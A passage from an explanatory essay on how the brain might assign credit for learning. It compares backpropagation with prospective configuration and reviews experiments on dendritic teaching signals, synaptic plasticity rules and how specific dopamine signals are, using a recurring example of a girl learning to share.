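2. With the middle neuron at 2/3, the predicted smell is too weak by 1/3. Backpropagation registers no error here, because the original prediction of the smell was right.
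3. Each weight changes by the mismatch at its far end times the activity at its near end. With a learning rate of 0.25, the river weight falls to 0.92 and the sound weight to 0.89, but the smell weight rises to 1.06.

The predicted sound again falls to 0.81, but the predicted smell falls only to 0.97 because the increase in the smell weight offsets most of the weakening of the shared connection. Song and colleagues measure this interference by the angle between the actual change in a network's outputs and the change required. In this example, the angle is about 28° for backpropagation and 10° for prospective configuration.

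In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration's advantage over backpropagation grew in deeper networks, where changes in different layers can interfere more with each other. Prospective configuration also did better when networks learned after every example, alternated between two tasks, or had to adapt when the meaning of their outputs changed. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, which made the comparison fair in that important respect. But the largest dataset they describe is a standard set of small colour photographs, which is far easier than ImageNet.

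They also fitted the theory to two sets of human data. In the first, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. They learned that the force pushed one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. After a period without force, they had one trial with the "blue" force on a red background. Their movements on blue backgrounds then changed, although they hadn't seen blue on that trial. The change was larger than after a trial with the "red" force on a blue background.

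In the model, hidden neurons represent the belief that the current context is the blue one or the red one. Even when the background is red, the familiar force partly activates the "blue" neuron, so the synapses from it can change. In the backpropagation model, the "blue" neuron stays silent when the background is red, and synapses from a silent neuron don't change.

The second set of data came from people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to pay out. Occasionally, the better option became the worse one. When an option failed to pay and a person switched to the other, brain scans showed a higher expected reward for the new choice, as if the first option's failure were evidence for the second. Standard reinforcement learning models don't predict this, but prospective configuration reproduced it with a hidden neuron that represented which option was currently better.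 If the girl's brain treated keeping and sharing as opposites in this way, a scolding for keeping the sweets could make sharing more attractive before she had tried it.

These results are suggestive, but they don't establish that the brain learns this way. Both experiments predate the theory, more abstract statistical models had already explained their results, and Song and colleagues chose the learning rates that best fit the data. They also compared their model with a feedforward network, which can't revise its guess about the context once the feedback arrives. A network with feedback connections might be able to, even if it were trained by backpropagation.

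Prospective configuration is also closer to backpropagation than the contrast suggests. Song and colleagues note that if the neurons take only the first few steps towards their settled state before the synapses change, learning is equivalent to backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model that learns much as backpropagation does when the teaching signal is weak, but learns from targets for each neuron's activity when the signal is strong. Theorists of equilibrium propagation regard the effect of a strong teaching signal as an inaccuracy, but Song and colleagues regard it as an advantage. Experimenters could therefore try to measure how far activity in the cortex moves before its synapses change.

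### Does "gradient-like" exclude anything?

In the bear example, the update from prospective configuration has a cosine of 0.92 with steepest descent, so it is strongly gradient-like even though the rule was intended as an alternative to gradient descent. There is a general reason to expect this similarity, because a small update lowers the loss only if it has a positive cosine with the descent direction. Any rule that improves performance in small steps is therefore gradient-like, whether it is Hebbian, a broadcast of reward or something nobody has thought of.

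The argument is sound, but it rules out very little. Half of all possible small changes to a network's weights would improve its performance at a given task, and every change in that half counts as gradient-like. If praise makes the girl better at sharing through many small synaptic changes, those changes must, on balance, be gradient-like with respect to sharing. This would be true even if her reward system were extremely crude, so it is almost no evidence that the system resembles the training of an artificial network.

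Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that many processes, including the laws of physics, can be viewed as optimizations. They therefore make two stronger claims, that the brain can adjust each neuron according to its contribution to the overall result, and that it can specify which cost functions to optimize. Similarly, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* concedes that its success in modelling the monkeys' brains with gradient descent may not be surprising. Gradient descent changes a network so that it does a task better, and the monkeys had become better at the task.

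The general argument requires only a positive cosine, however small, so it doesn't show how precise an update is. Measuring the cosine in a brain would be more informative, but a moderate value could be misleading, because synapses also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to learning. If a perfect gradient step came with random changes of the same overall size, the measured cosine would be only about 0.7.

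The argument also does not identify the objective. A small change that makes the girl share while her mother is watching could bring her closer to being fair, to pleasing her mother and to avoiding a scolding. The change would be gradient-like for all three objectives, although they are different values and would lead her to behave differently when she is alone.

A learner may do better over a lifetime with a rule that follows the current task's gradient less closely, even if that rule looks inefficient on the task itself. *Beyond gradients* proposes that a brain could separately control which inputs a group of neurons responds to and which pattern of activity they produce. The resulting updates need not align with the gradient of any one task, and this can protect earlier learning. However, any small update that improves the current task must still have a positive cosine with that task's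 descent direction.

This argument applies only to small updates. In the two-connection chain, a learning rate of 1 would move the weights along steepest descent from 0.5 and 2 to 2.5 and 2.5. The output would jump from 1 to 6.25, and the loss would rise from 0.5 to about 9. A large update can also lower the loss even when a small step in the same direction would raise it. Changing the weights to −1 and −2 gives an output of 2 and a loss of zero, although this update is about 125° away from steepest descent. If BTSP can triple a synapse's strength within a few events, its updates may be too large for the argument to apply.

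### Different solutions to the same error

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* uses two models of excitability to illustrate that the same cost function can lead to different changes. In a brain, the way a synapse's current strength affects its next change can determine which solution learning reaches.

Suppose two things encourage the girl to share. The thought of her brother's disappointment has a weight of 0.1, and her mother's presence has a weight of 0.9. Both are active whenever she gets praise, and learning continues until their combined weight is 2.

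| Rule | Thought of her brother | Mother's presence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Additive: both weights rise by the same amount | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Multiplicative: both weights rise by the same percentage | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Both rules reduce the error at every small step and end with no error. While her mother is in the room, she behaves the same way under either rule. But suppose her wish to keep the sweets has a strength of 0.4. When she is alone and thinks of her brother, she shares the sweets under the additive rule but keeps them under the multiplicative rule. Although the praise and the objective were identical, only under the additive rule did she learn a reason to share that doesn't depend on her mother.

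A rule like BTSP, which strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, would favour the thought of her brother even more than the additive rule does. No one knows whether the synapses behind human motives follow any of these rules.

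## Do cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals?

Two cortical neurons with opposite effects on an animal's behaviour should receive opposite teaching signals if the cortex approximates backpropagation, but the same signal if it has only a broadcast. This was hard to check because nobody knew what a given neuron contributed to behaviour. Valerio Francioni, who worked on the problem at MIT, explained the difficulty to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences with the example of someone learning the piano. He could record changes in the learner's brain that accompanied better playing, but he couldn't improve the playing by altering neurons, because he wouldn't know which should become more active and which less.

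His team got round this by deciding what the neurons would do. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) connected a few neurons in each mouse to a picture on a screen, in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Nature published the study on 25 February 2026, and the January 2025 preprint describes the experiment in detail.

### A task with a known right answer

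Each mouse ran on a treadmill with its head fixed under a microscope. Its neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The researchers chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−, which were intermingled in the same patch of tissue.

A computer subtracted the average activity of the P− neurons from that of the P+ neurons and used the result to rotate a striped pattern in steps of 15°. P+ activity turned the stripes towards a horizontal target, and P− activity turned them away. A mouse got a drop of sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds, and three seconds of black screen if it didn't.

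The error was the distance from the target, and the computer's formula determined how each neuron affected the error. With four neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron brought the result a quarter of a unit closer to the target, and one extra unit in a P− neuron took it a quarter of a unit further away. The experimenters therefore knew which way each neuron's activity should change, as we did for the middle neuron in the two-connection chain.

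The researchers set the target so that each mouse's untrained activity would reach it on about half the trials. Six mice trained for 14 days. Their success rate averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. The mice improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

If activity drops equally in four P− neurons and stays the same in four P+ neurons, the change has a cosine of 0.71 with the best direction for those eight neurons. An equal drop in all eight would have a cosine of 0, so the mice couldn't have solved the task by becoming generally less aroused. But their success doesn't show how they learned, because random variation in the neurons' activity, combined with a broadcast reward, could eventually have produced the same change. To distinguish this from learning through individual teaching signals,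 the researchers had to look for the signals themselves.

### Comparing a neuron's dendrite with its cell body

The researchers looked in the apical dendrites, where several theories locate the error. A glowing dendrite is little evidence of an error signal by itself, because the neuron's own spikes also travel back up into the dendrite. The researchers therefore measured each neuron at two points on the trunk of its apical dendrite, one near the cell body and one much further up. When both points lit up within half a second of each other, the researchers compared the sizes of the two events.

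For each neuron, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the size of events in the upper dendrite to their size near the cell body, then measured how far each event fell above or below the line. For example, if an event of size 10 near the cell body usually comes with one of size 8 in the upper dendrite, a dendritic event of size 9 has a mismatch of +1 and counts as amplified, while one of size 7 has a mismatch of −1 and counts as attenuated. Earlier work in brain slices had found that, for the same number of spikes, the dendritic signal was larger when current entered the upper trunk than when it entered the cell body. The mismatch therefore indirectly measures how much input reached the upper dendrite, where feedback arrives.

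The surrounding neurons' activity over the previous two seconds partly predicted the mismatch. The prediction worked for about a fifth of the neurons, and in those it was correct for about 61% of events, compared with 50% for guessing. Anaesthesia, which probably reduces feedback, also reduced the mismatch.

The mismatches also contained information about whether the mouse was succeeding. A classifier using all the neurons recorded in a session distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy in the two seconds after the trial ended, compared with 52% on shuffled data. In the two seconds before the end, it predicted the outcome with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% on shuffled data. Both effects are small, and reward may not fully explain the first, because the mice saw horizontal stripes after a success and a black screen after a failure.

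### Opposite signals in the two groups

The main test divided the task into two-second windows in which the error was either shrinking or growing. A broadcast progress signal should amplify dendritic activity in both groups when the error shrinks, while individual signals should have opposite effects on the two groups. The table gives the average mismatch in standard deviations.

| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
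|---|---|---|
| Error shrinking | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error growing | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The P+ dendrites were relatively amplified when things were improving, and the P− dendrites when things were getting worse. A single number broadcast to every neuron doesn't produce this pattern. Because the neurons were assigned to the two groups at random, no pathway could have evolved to serve the P+ neurons in particular, so the mouse's brain had to learn the distinction during the experiment.

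The differences are only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, so they are visible in averages but not in single events. The preprint's statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. Six mice can have at most 30 P+ neurons between them, yet one test lists 292, so it must count the same neurons again on different days, and repeated recordings of one neuron are not independent evidence. The consistency across mice is more reassuring. All six showed the pattern, which would have had a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each mouse had been equally likely to show the pattern or its reverse.

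Francioni and colleagues also found that the dendritic signal followed the change in the error, whereas a backpropagation signal would depend on the error itself. Suppose the stripes are at 45°, halfway to the target. Backpropagation would give a P+ neuron the same signal to become more active whether the stripes had just come up from 30° or slipped back from 60°. The measured signal differed between those two cases.

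This makes it harder to see how the signal could guide learning. When the error grew, the P− dendrites were amplified, although the P− neurons needed to become less active. If amplification always led a neuron to become more active, the signal would push neurons in the wrong direction whenever the error grew. It could still push them in the right direction overall during a successful trial. Suppose the stripes go from 30° to 90° in five steps forwards and one step back, and each step forwards adds 1 to the signal in the P+ dendrites and subtracts 1 in the P− dendrites, with the reverse for a step back. The signal then totals +4 for the P+ neurons and −4 for the P− neurons, which is correct for both. The experiment didn't establish whether synapses add up the signal in this way.

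### Could the dendrites be following something else?

In this task, the error depends on the activity of the neurons under study, and it shrinks when the P+ neurons become more active relative to the P− neurons. A dendrite that got more input whenever neurons like its own were active would therefore seem to track the error, even if it received no information about the error.

The researchers tested the simplest version of this explanation by looking only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active when the error was shrinking and when it was growing. The pattern remained. But it also appeared in bystander neurons, which tended to be active along with the P+ or P− neurons but were ignored by the computer. The correct teaching signal for bystander neurons would be zero unless they influenced the P+ or P− neurons through the brain's own wiring. The dendritic signal may therefore depend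 more on which neurons are active together than on which ones turn the stripes. If so, it would give some credit to neurons that were active during a success but didn't contribute to it, much as the girl's praise strengthened the link to the red cup.

The way spikes travel back into dendrites could also cause a mismatch. Neuroscientists call this backpropagation too, although it has nothing to do with the algorithm. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* describes these spikes as unreliable signals. Later spikes in a series often reach the dendrite weaker than the first, faster firing sometimes makes them stronger, and a single dendrite's response varies between recordings made a few minutes apart. Random variation wouldn't give two randomly chosen groups opposite signals, but a difference in firing patterns might, if P+ neurons fired in tighter bursts while the error was shrinking.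 Calcium imaging at 15 frames a second can't separate the spikes in a burst, so it could miss such a difference.

Francioni and colleagues leave open how much of the signal teaches the neuron and how much is part of the neuron's current computation. They also don't know where the signal comes from. It could come from higher cortical areas, arise in local circuits, or depend on chemicals such as dopamine. The results are also compatible with target propagation.

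An experiment from another laboratory bears on whether such signals guide learning. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) recorded layer 5 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice that had learned to lick a left or right spout in response to a sound. They compared cell bodies with the tuft, the branching tip of the apical dendrite. They then moved both spouts to the right, so that the old rightward lick now hit the left spout. On trials that called for the right spout, the mice licked the left one 42% of the time, up from 6% before the move.

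The mice corrected their movement after only some of these errors, and the tuft showed extra activity specifically associated with the corrections. A pure error signal should appear after every error, whether or not the animal corrects it. Activity in these dendrites that looks like an error signal may therefore help the mouse adjust its current movement, although it could also affect learning. Scheib and colleagues didn't repeat the MIT experiment. They studied a different brain area, imaged tufts and cell bodies on alternate days, and used a task that didn't reveal which way each neuron's activity should change.

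### Removing the signal

Correlations can't show that the dendritic signal causes learning, so the MIT team tried to remove the signal. Layer 1, the top layer of the cortex, contains inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites. In a second group of mice, apparently four of them, the researchers used light to activate these cells throughout the task.

The difference between the P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the classifier could no longer identify rewarded or successful trials. The mice also failed to learn, succeeding on 56% of trials in the last six days, compared with 80% for the mice without the light. The researchers had set the target with the light on, so the mice didn't fail merely because the light had made the task harder from the start.

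However, besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut the rate of calcium events near the cell body almost fivefold in recordings of layer 5 neurons. Neurons that are so much less active might learn badly under any rule, including a Hebbian rule or a broadcast of reward. The drop in activity may also partly explain why the classifier failed, since it recorded a zero for every neuron without an event. The experiment shows that the mice couldn't learn under such strong inhibition, but it is weaker evidence that they needed a separate teaching signal for each neuron.

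A sharper test would use the interface to switch one neuron from the P+ group to the P− group halfway through training, without changing anything else. If the neuron receives an individual teaching signal, that signal should reverse after the switch, and the neuron's activity should then begin to fall. If its dendrite merely follows the neurons that are usually active with it, the dendrite's signal should stay the same until the pattern of which neurons are active together changes. Experimenters could also change the signal in a few dendrites while leaving the cell bodies about as active as before, to distinguish the effects of losing a teaching signal from those of a general loss of activity.

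### Rising and falling activity in a dish

A teaching signal also has to change synapses. In O'Reilly's theory, a synapse responds to the change in activity between a prediction and the outcome that follows about a tenth of a second later. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested this in slices of hippocampus from mice aged 16 to 18 days.

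The researchers stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second, and injected a weaker current into the receiving neuron at the lower rate and a stronger one at the higher rate. Each run lasted 200 milliseconds, and activity either stayed at one level throughout or switched to the other halfway through. After ten runs, they tracked the strength of the synapses for up to 45 minutes.

The theory predicts the change with this formula:

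change in weight = (sender × receiver, second half) − (sender × receiver, first half)

Let low activity be 1 and high activity be 2. If both neurons go from low to high, the result is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = +3. A simple Hebbian rule would add the two products instead, giving 5. In the table, a final strength of 100% means no change, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Activity in the two halves | O'Reilly's rule | Simple Hebbian rule | Strength after 30–35 minutes | Neurons |
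|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | +3 | 5 | 142% ± 15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | −3 | 5 | 73% ± 10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 2 | 112% ± 15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 8 | 109% ± 8 | 11 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence. Those two sets of synapses received the same total stimulation in different orders, yet one set grew stronger and the other weaker. A rule that depends only on total activity can't explain this difference, which is nearly four times its standard error.

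The claim that steady activity changes nothing has weaker support. From the reported figures, the difference in effect between rising activity and steady activity at 50 is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 11 or 12 neurons in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest strengthening under steady activity. Jang and colleagues add that the receiving neurons often fired less than intended, so the labels 25 and 50 describe the stimulation better than they describe the neurons' firing.

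The tissue was also hippocampal, while the theory is mainly about the neocortex. O'Reilly co-wrote the paper and presents the result as support for his own theory. The data are still evidence, but they come from a first test by people who hoped for this result. The experimenters imposed the rise and fall, so the result suggests that a synapse can respond correctly to such a signal if one arrives. In a living brain, something would still have to raise activity in the neurons that should contribute more and lower it in those that should contribute less.

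This experiment and the one at MIT both involve rates of change, but of different things. Jang and colleagues changed a neuron's own activity within a fifth of a second. Francioni and colleagues compared dendritic signals with the change in the mouse's error over two seconds, long enough for ten of O'Reilly's cycles. The dendritic results therefore neither confirm nor contradict his theory.

### More than one rule in a neuron

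Most of the models so far apply one rule to all of a neuron's incoming synapses. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. They found that in upper-layer neurons, synapses on the apical dendrites followed different rules from synapses on the basal dendrites, the shorter branches around the cell body.

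Synapses on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while those on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening at basal synapses but did not affect apical synapses.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* quotes the senior author, Takaki Komiyama, as saying that the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The discovery makes a single learning rule for the whole neuron less plausible. It identifies which synapses grow stronger, but a theory of credit assignment also has to explain why strengthening those synapses improves the movement.

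The basal rule looks Hebbian, although an error could influence it indirectly. In the model by Sacramento and colleagues, feedback to the apical dendrite slightly changes the neuron's firing, which then affects the basal synapses. The apical rule is harder to fit into such models, because strengthening synapses when their neighbours are active would not obviously make the feedback connections match the forward ones.

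Fear conditioning, in which an animal learns that a sound predicts something unpleasant, can also affect one part of a neuron more than another. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after this training, neurons in the mouse auditory cortex responded more strongly to sound in their tuft dendrites but not in their basal dendrites. The neurons' output also increased.

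### How high on the ladder?

If the signal in the MIT experiment does teach, it is more specific than a signal that is the same for every neuron. Two groups of neurons in the same patch of cortex received signals of opposite sign, though the neurons had been assigned to those groups at random.

The experiment doesn't quite show that each neuron receives its own number. Every P+ neuron had the same effect on the stripes, so the right signal was the same for all of them. A brain that only sorted its neurons into "helping" and "hindering" would have produced the same averages as one that calculated a separate value for each. Experimenters could distinguish the two by giving the neurons unequal effects, so that one turned the stripes four times as far as another, and then checking whether the dendritic signals differed in proportion. The evidence is even further from showing that every synapse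 receives an exact value. The MIT team measured one mismatch per neuron, and the experiments that followed synapses more closely didn't measure how much each synapse contributed to an error.

This evidence makes the cortex look less dependent on a crude broadcast than Byrnes's description of TD learning might suggest. The task also resembles the proposed test of his view, which would compare neurons that promote a rewarded choice with neurons that oppose it. It differs in that the mice could see the stripes move, so their brains may have learned from this visual feedback as well as from the sugar water.

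None of these experiments studied values. The MIT mice were thirsty before training began, so they already wanted the sugar water and only had to learn how to get it. The mice in the frontal and motor cortex experiments were learning movements, and the hippocampal experiments used brain slices rather than live animals. Fear conditioning comes closest, because the animal learns to fear a sound, but the recordings from auditory cortex measured how strongly neurons respond to the sound, not what makes it frightening.

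## How specific is the dopamine signal?

The claim that reward shapes values depends on dopamine more than on any other signal. Most of the forebrain's dopamine comes from neurons in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. These neurons' axons spread mainly through the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives input from the cortex.

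The classic finding is that dopamine neurons fire a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reviews the evidence that these bursts signal a reward prediction error and strengthen recently active synapses in the striatum. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains that, in the standard theory, the expectation used to calculate the error is a single quantity. The theory also holds that all dopamine neurons send essentially the same error. This would put dopamine on the second rung of the ladder, where every neuron gets the same number.

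### One neuron, a million synapses

Bolam and Pissadaki (2012), in *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, argued that dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra are especially vulnerable in Parkinson's disease because their axons are so large that the cells can barely get enough energy to maintain them. The paper's figures also show how many synapses have to share a signal.

| In one hemisphere | Rat | Human |
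|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra | 12,000 | 382,000 |
| Volume of the striatum | 20 mm³ | 6,280 mm³ |
| Synapses per dopamine neuron in the striatum | 102,000 to 245,000 | 1 to 2.4 million |

By comparison, the main type of neuron in a rat's striatum forms only 300 to 500 synapses. The human synapse counts are extrapolations that assume the same density as in rats. The number of human dopamine neurons is uncertain too. *Parkinson's Disease*, a review of why these neurons die, gives a range of 200,000 to 420,000 for an adult. If that range covers both hemispheres, each neuron has to supply two to four times as much tissue as Bolam and Pissadaki assumed.

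The table lists the number of synapses that dopamine neurons form, but the synapses they adjust are mostly those that bring signals from the cortex. These are on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on the receiving neuron. A rat has about 2.8 million of the main type of striatal neuron in each hemisphere, and each neuron has 6,250 to 15,000 spines. That is 1.4 to 3.5 million spines per dopamine neuron. Only about one in 15 of the spines with input from the cortex or thalamus also has a dopamine synapse, so the others depend on dopamine that diffuses from nearby.

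The same figures limit how specific the signal can be. A rat has one nigral dopamine neuron for roughly every 230 of these striatal neurons. Even if the dopamine neurons all fired differently, they couldn't send each striatal neuron an independent signal.

Overlap between the axons reduces specificity further. According to *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson's disease*, a single dopamine neuron in a rodent reaches about 2.7% of the neurons in the striatum on its side of the brain, and 95 to 194 dopamine neurons influence each striatal neuron. If each striatal neuron responded to the average of 100 randomly chosen dopamine neurons, those averages would differ from one another only about a tenth as much as individual dopamine neurons do.

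A dopamine neuron may release different amounts of dopamine in different places, though, which would allow a more specific signal than the cell counts suggest. *Axonal Modulation of Striatal Dopamine Release by Local γ-Aminobutyric Acid (GABA) Signalling* describes how nearby cells could influence release at the axon, independently of what makes the cell body fire.

### A window of about a second

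A signal that spreads widely can still be selective if it works only at certain moments. Yagishita's doctoral thesis, *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, measured this timing in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for learning from reward. Its main result appeared in *Science* in 2014.

1. A laser released glutamate, the chemical messenger that cortical neurons use, at a single spine, and an electrode made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards. Ten such pairings took about a second.
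2. A flash of blue light made the dopamine fibres release dopamine, at a delay that varied between experiments.
3. After 15 rounds, the spine's size showed whether the synapse had grown stronger, since larger spines tend to have stronger synapses.

Spines grew most when the dopamine came 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairings. Dopamine that came a second before the pairings started or five seconds after didn't help. Yagishita puts the window at 0.3 to 2 seconds, although only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second gave significantly more growth than no dopamine.

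*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* points out that these delays are measured from the start of the pairings, which lasted a second. Measured from the end of the pairings, the window closes after about one second. If the girl's brain has the same window, her brother's smile a second after she shares could strengthen the synapses that led her to share, but her mother's praise three seconds after would come too late unless something had kept those synapses active.

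Neighbouring spines that received no glutamate didn't grow. Yagishita traced this selectivity to two enzymes. Dopamine and the neuron's firing together activated the first enzyme in both the stimulated spine and its neighbours. That enzyme removed a brake on the second, which became strongly active only in the spine that had received glutamate. So the dopamine signal was the same for all the spines, and each spine's recent input determined whether it grew. This is the three-factor rule, so a spine that was active because of the red cup would grow too.

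The same burst can also affect different kinds of neuron differently. Yagishita studied neurons with D1 dopamine receptors, and blocking those receptors prevented the growth. Other striatal neurons have D2 receptors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) describes D1 neurons as learning mainly from positive errors and D2 neurons as learning mainly from negative ones. This difference makes learning more selective without extra teaching signals. But a neuron's receptors are lasting, so they carry no information about whether the neuron helped on a particular occasion.

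### Neurons with different expectations

The standard theory assumes that all dopamine neurons compare a reward with the same expectation. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that different neurons use different expectations, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The idea comes from AI, where systems often learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

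Suppose that when the girl shares, her father praises her warmly half the time, worth 1, and says nothing the other half, worth 0. An ordinary prediction settles at the average, 0.5. A prediction that moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative error of the same size settles at 0.75, where the rises (3 × 0.25) balance the falls (1 × 0.75). One with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. If her father then gives her mild praise worth 0.6, the three errors are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.35, respectively.

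| Type of prediction | Expected reward | Error after mild praise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Pessimistic | 0.25 | +0.35 |

Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier recordings from single dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less. The mouse with the most recorded neurons had both kinds, six of one and five of the other, so differences between mice can't fully explain the result. The amount of water at which a neuron switched from firing less to firing more was also fairly consistent between the two halves of the data.

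In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% odour, closer to their response to the 90% odour, and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total. Researchers had seen similar variation before but had mostly treated it as measurement error or a side issue. Dabney and colleagues note that one of the earliest studies of reward probability and dopamine mentioned it only in a footnote.

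This is good evidence that dopamine neurons don't all send the same number, but the numbers all concern how much reward came. After the mild praise, an optimistic neuron would tend to weaken active synapses and a pessimistic neuron would tend to strengthen them, whether or not those synapses had helped the girl share. Having both kinds could help her brain represent how unpredictable her father is, but it wouldn't help with credit assignment.

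The differences might also be lost in the striatum if each striatal neuron mixes signals from many dopamine neurons at random. Dabney and colleagues leave open how each error signal reaches the matching prediction. Mixing may be less severe for the neurons they studied, because in rats, by Bolam and Pissadaki's estimate, a dopamine neuron from the ventral tegmental area forms only about an eighth as many striatal synapses as one from the substantia nigra.

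### Errors about actions

In some parts of the striatum, dopamine may not signal reward at all. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to choose between two ports. One port gave water when the mice heard mostly low tones, and the other when they heard mostly high tones. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum in seven mice and in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, in ten.

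Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to water. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this second signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. If the girl's brain gives sharing a probability of 0.2 and she shares, the error is 0.8, whether or not her mother praises her. Once sharing is routine and the probability is 0.95, the error is only 0.05.

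The tail signal fitted this interpretation. It shrank as the mice learned which way to turn after each sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same movement. It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Simpler explanations based on movement, novelty or salience (how strongly something stands out) each failed to match some of the results.

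Greenstreet and colleagues also triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice made a particular choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice, but they neither sought nor avoided places where they received the same stimulation. Dopamine could therefore strengthen a habit without being pleasant. Mice without a normal dopamine supply to the tail learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the others.

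In a computer model, action prediction errors couldn't teach the task alone, because a learner that only repeats its past choices keeps choosing at random if it started at random. Combined with reward learning, they made the model learn faster. If the same is true of the girl, praise might start her sharing, and repetition might then keep her sharing after her parents stopped praising her. But she would then be sharing out of habit, which is less than caring whether the shares are fair.

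These results show that two regions can receive different dopamine signals during the same action. They also suggest a difference between the two sides of the brain, since each tail responds mainly to turns towards the opposite side. However, the events of the task explained only about 5.5% of the variation in the tail signal, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as a puff of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that different types of dopamine neuron might carry the movement and threat signals.

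### Errors about part of the situation

Many dopamine experiments use animals that already know the task, but *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 mice from their first day of training. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. Thirty mice learned to do this at least 70% of the time, typically after 19 days and about 3,400 trials.

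Some mice learned how to respond to both patterns. Others learned only about one, such as the pattern on the right, and chose left whenever they didn't see it. Both strategies worked about equally well. A mouse's early habit of favouring one side predicted which pattern it would use weeks later.

The researchers measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region important for habits. In mice that used only one pattern, dopamine rose when that pattern appeared but not when the other did, even when the mice were equally accurate with both. The standard theory can't easily explain this. If a mouse that uses only the right-hand pattern chooses correctly 80% of the time whichever pattern appears, and a reward is worth 1, then its expected reward is 0.8 for both patterns.

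| Pattern on the screen | Error if the prediction uses everything the mouse knows | Error if it uses only the learned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Right (the mouse uses it) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Left (the mouse ignores it) | 0.2 | 1 |

The recordings matched the last column. The dopamine response to water was small after the pattern the mouse used and large after the one it ignored. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues (2024) also found that dopamine depends on what an animal has inferred about a task. When the researchers changed the rules, the mice discarded what they had learned, and their dopamine responses to cues and outcomes were no longer correlated.

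Liebana and colleagues then tested whether the signal drives learning. When they suppressed dopamine release in this region throughout training, five mice stayed at about 50% accuracy. They also triggered dopamine release after wrong choices in trained mice that used one pattern. This made the mice less accurate when that pattern was on the screen, but had no clear effect on their other choices. Giving mice water after wrong choices affected a much wider range of choices, including those on trials with no pattern. Water must therefore affect learning through more than this one dopamine signal.

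To explain these results, the researchers built a network with two layers of adjustable weights and three prediction errors. The first layer represents the cortex and learns from an error based on everything the network knows. The second layer represents the connections from cortex to striatum. It has one pathway for the patterns and another for everything that stays the same from trial to trial, and each pathway learns from its own error. A network with a single error for all its weights could reproduce the mice's behaviour, but not the difference between triggering dopamine and giving water.

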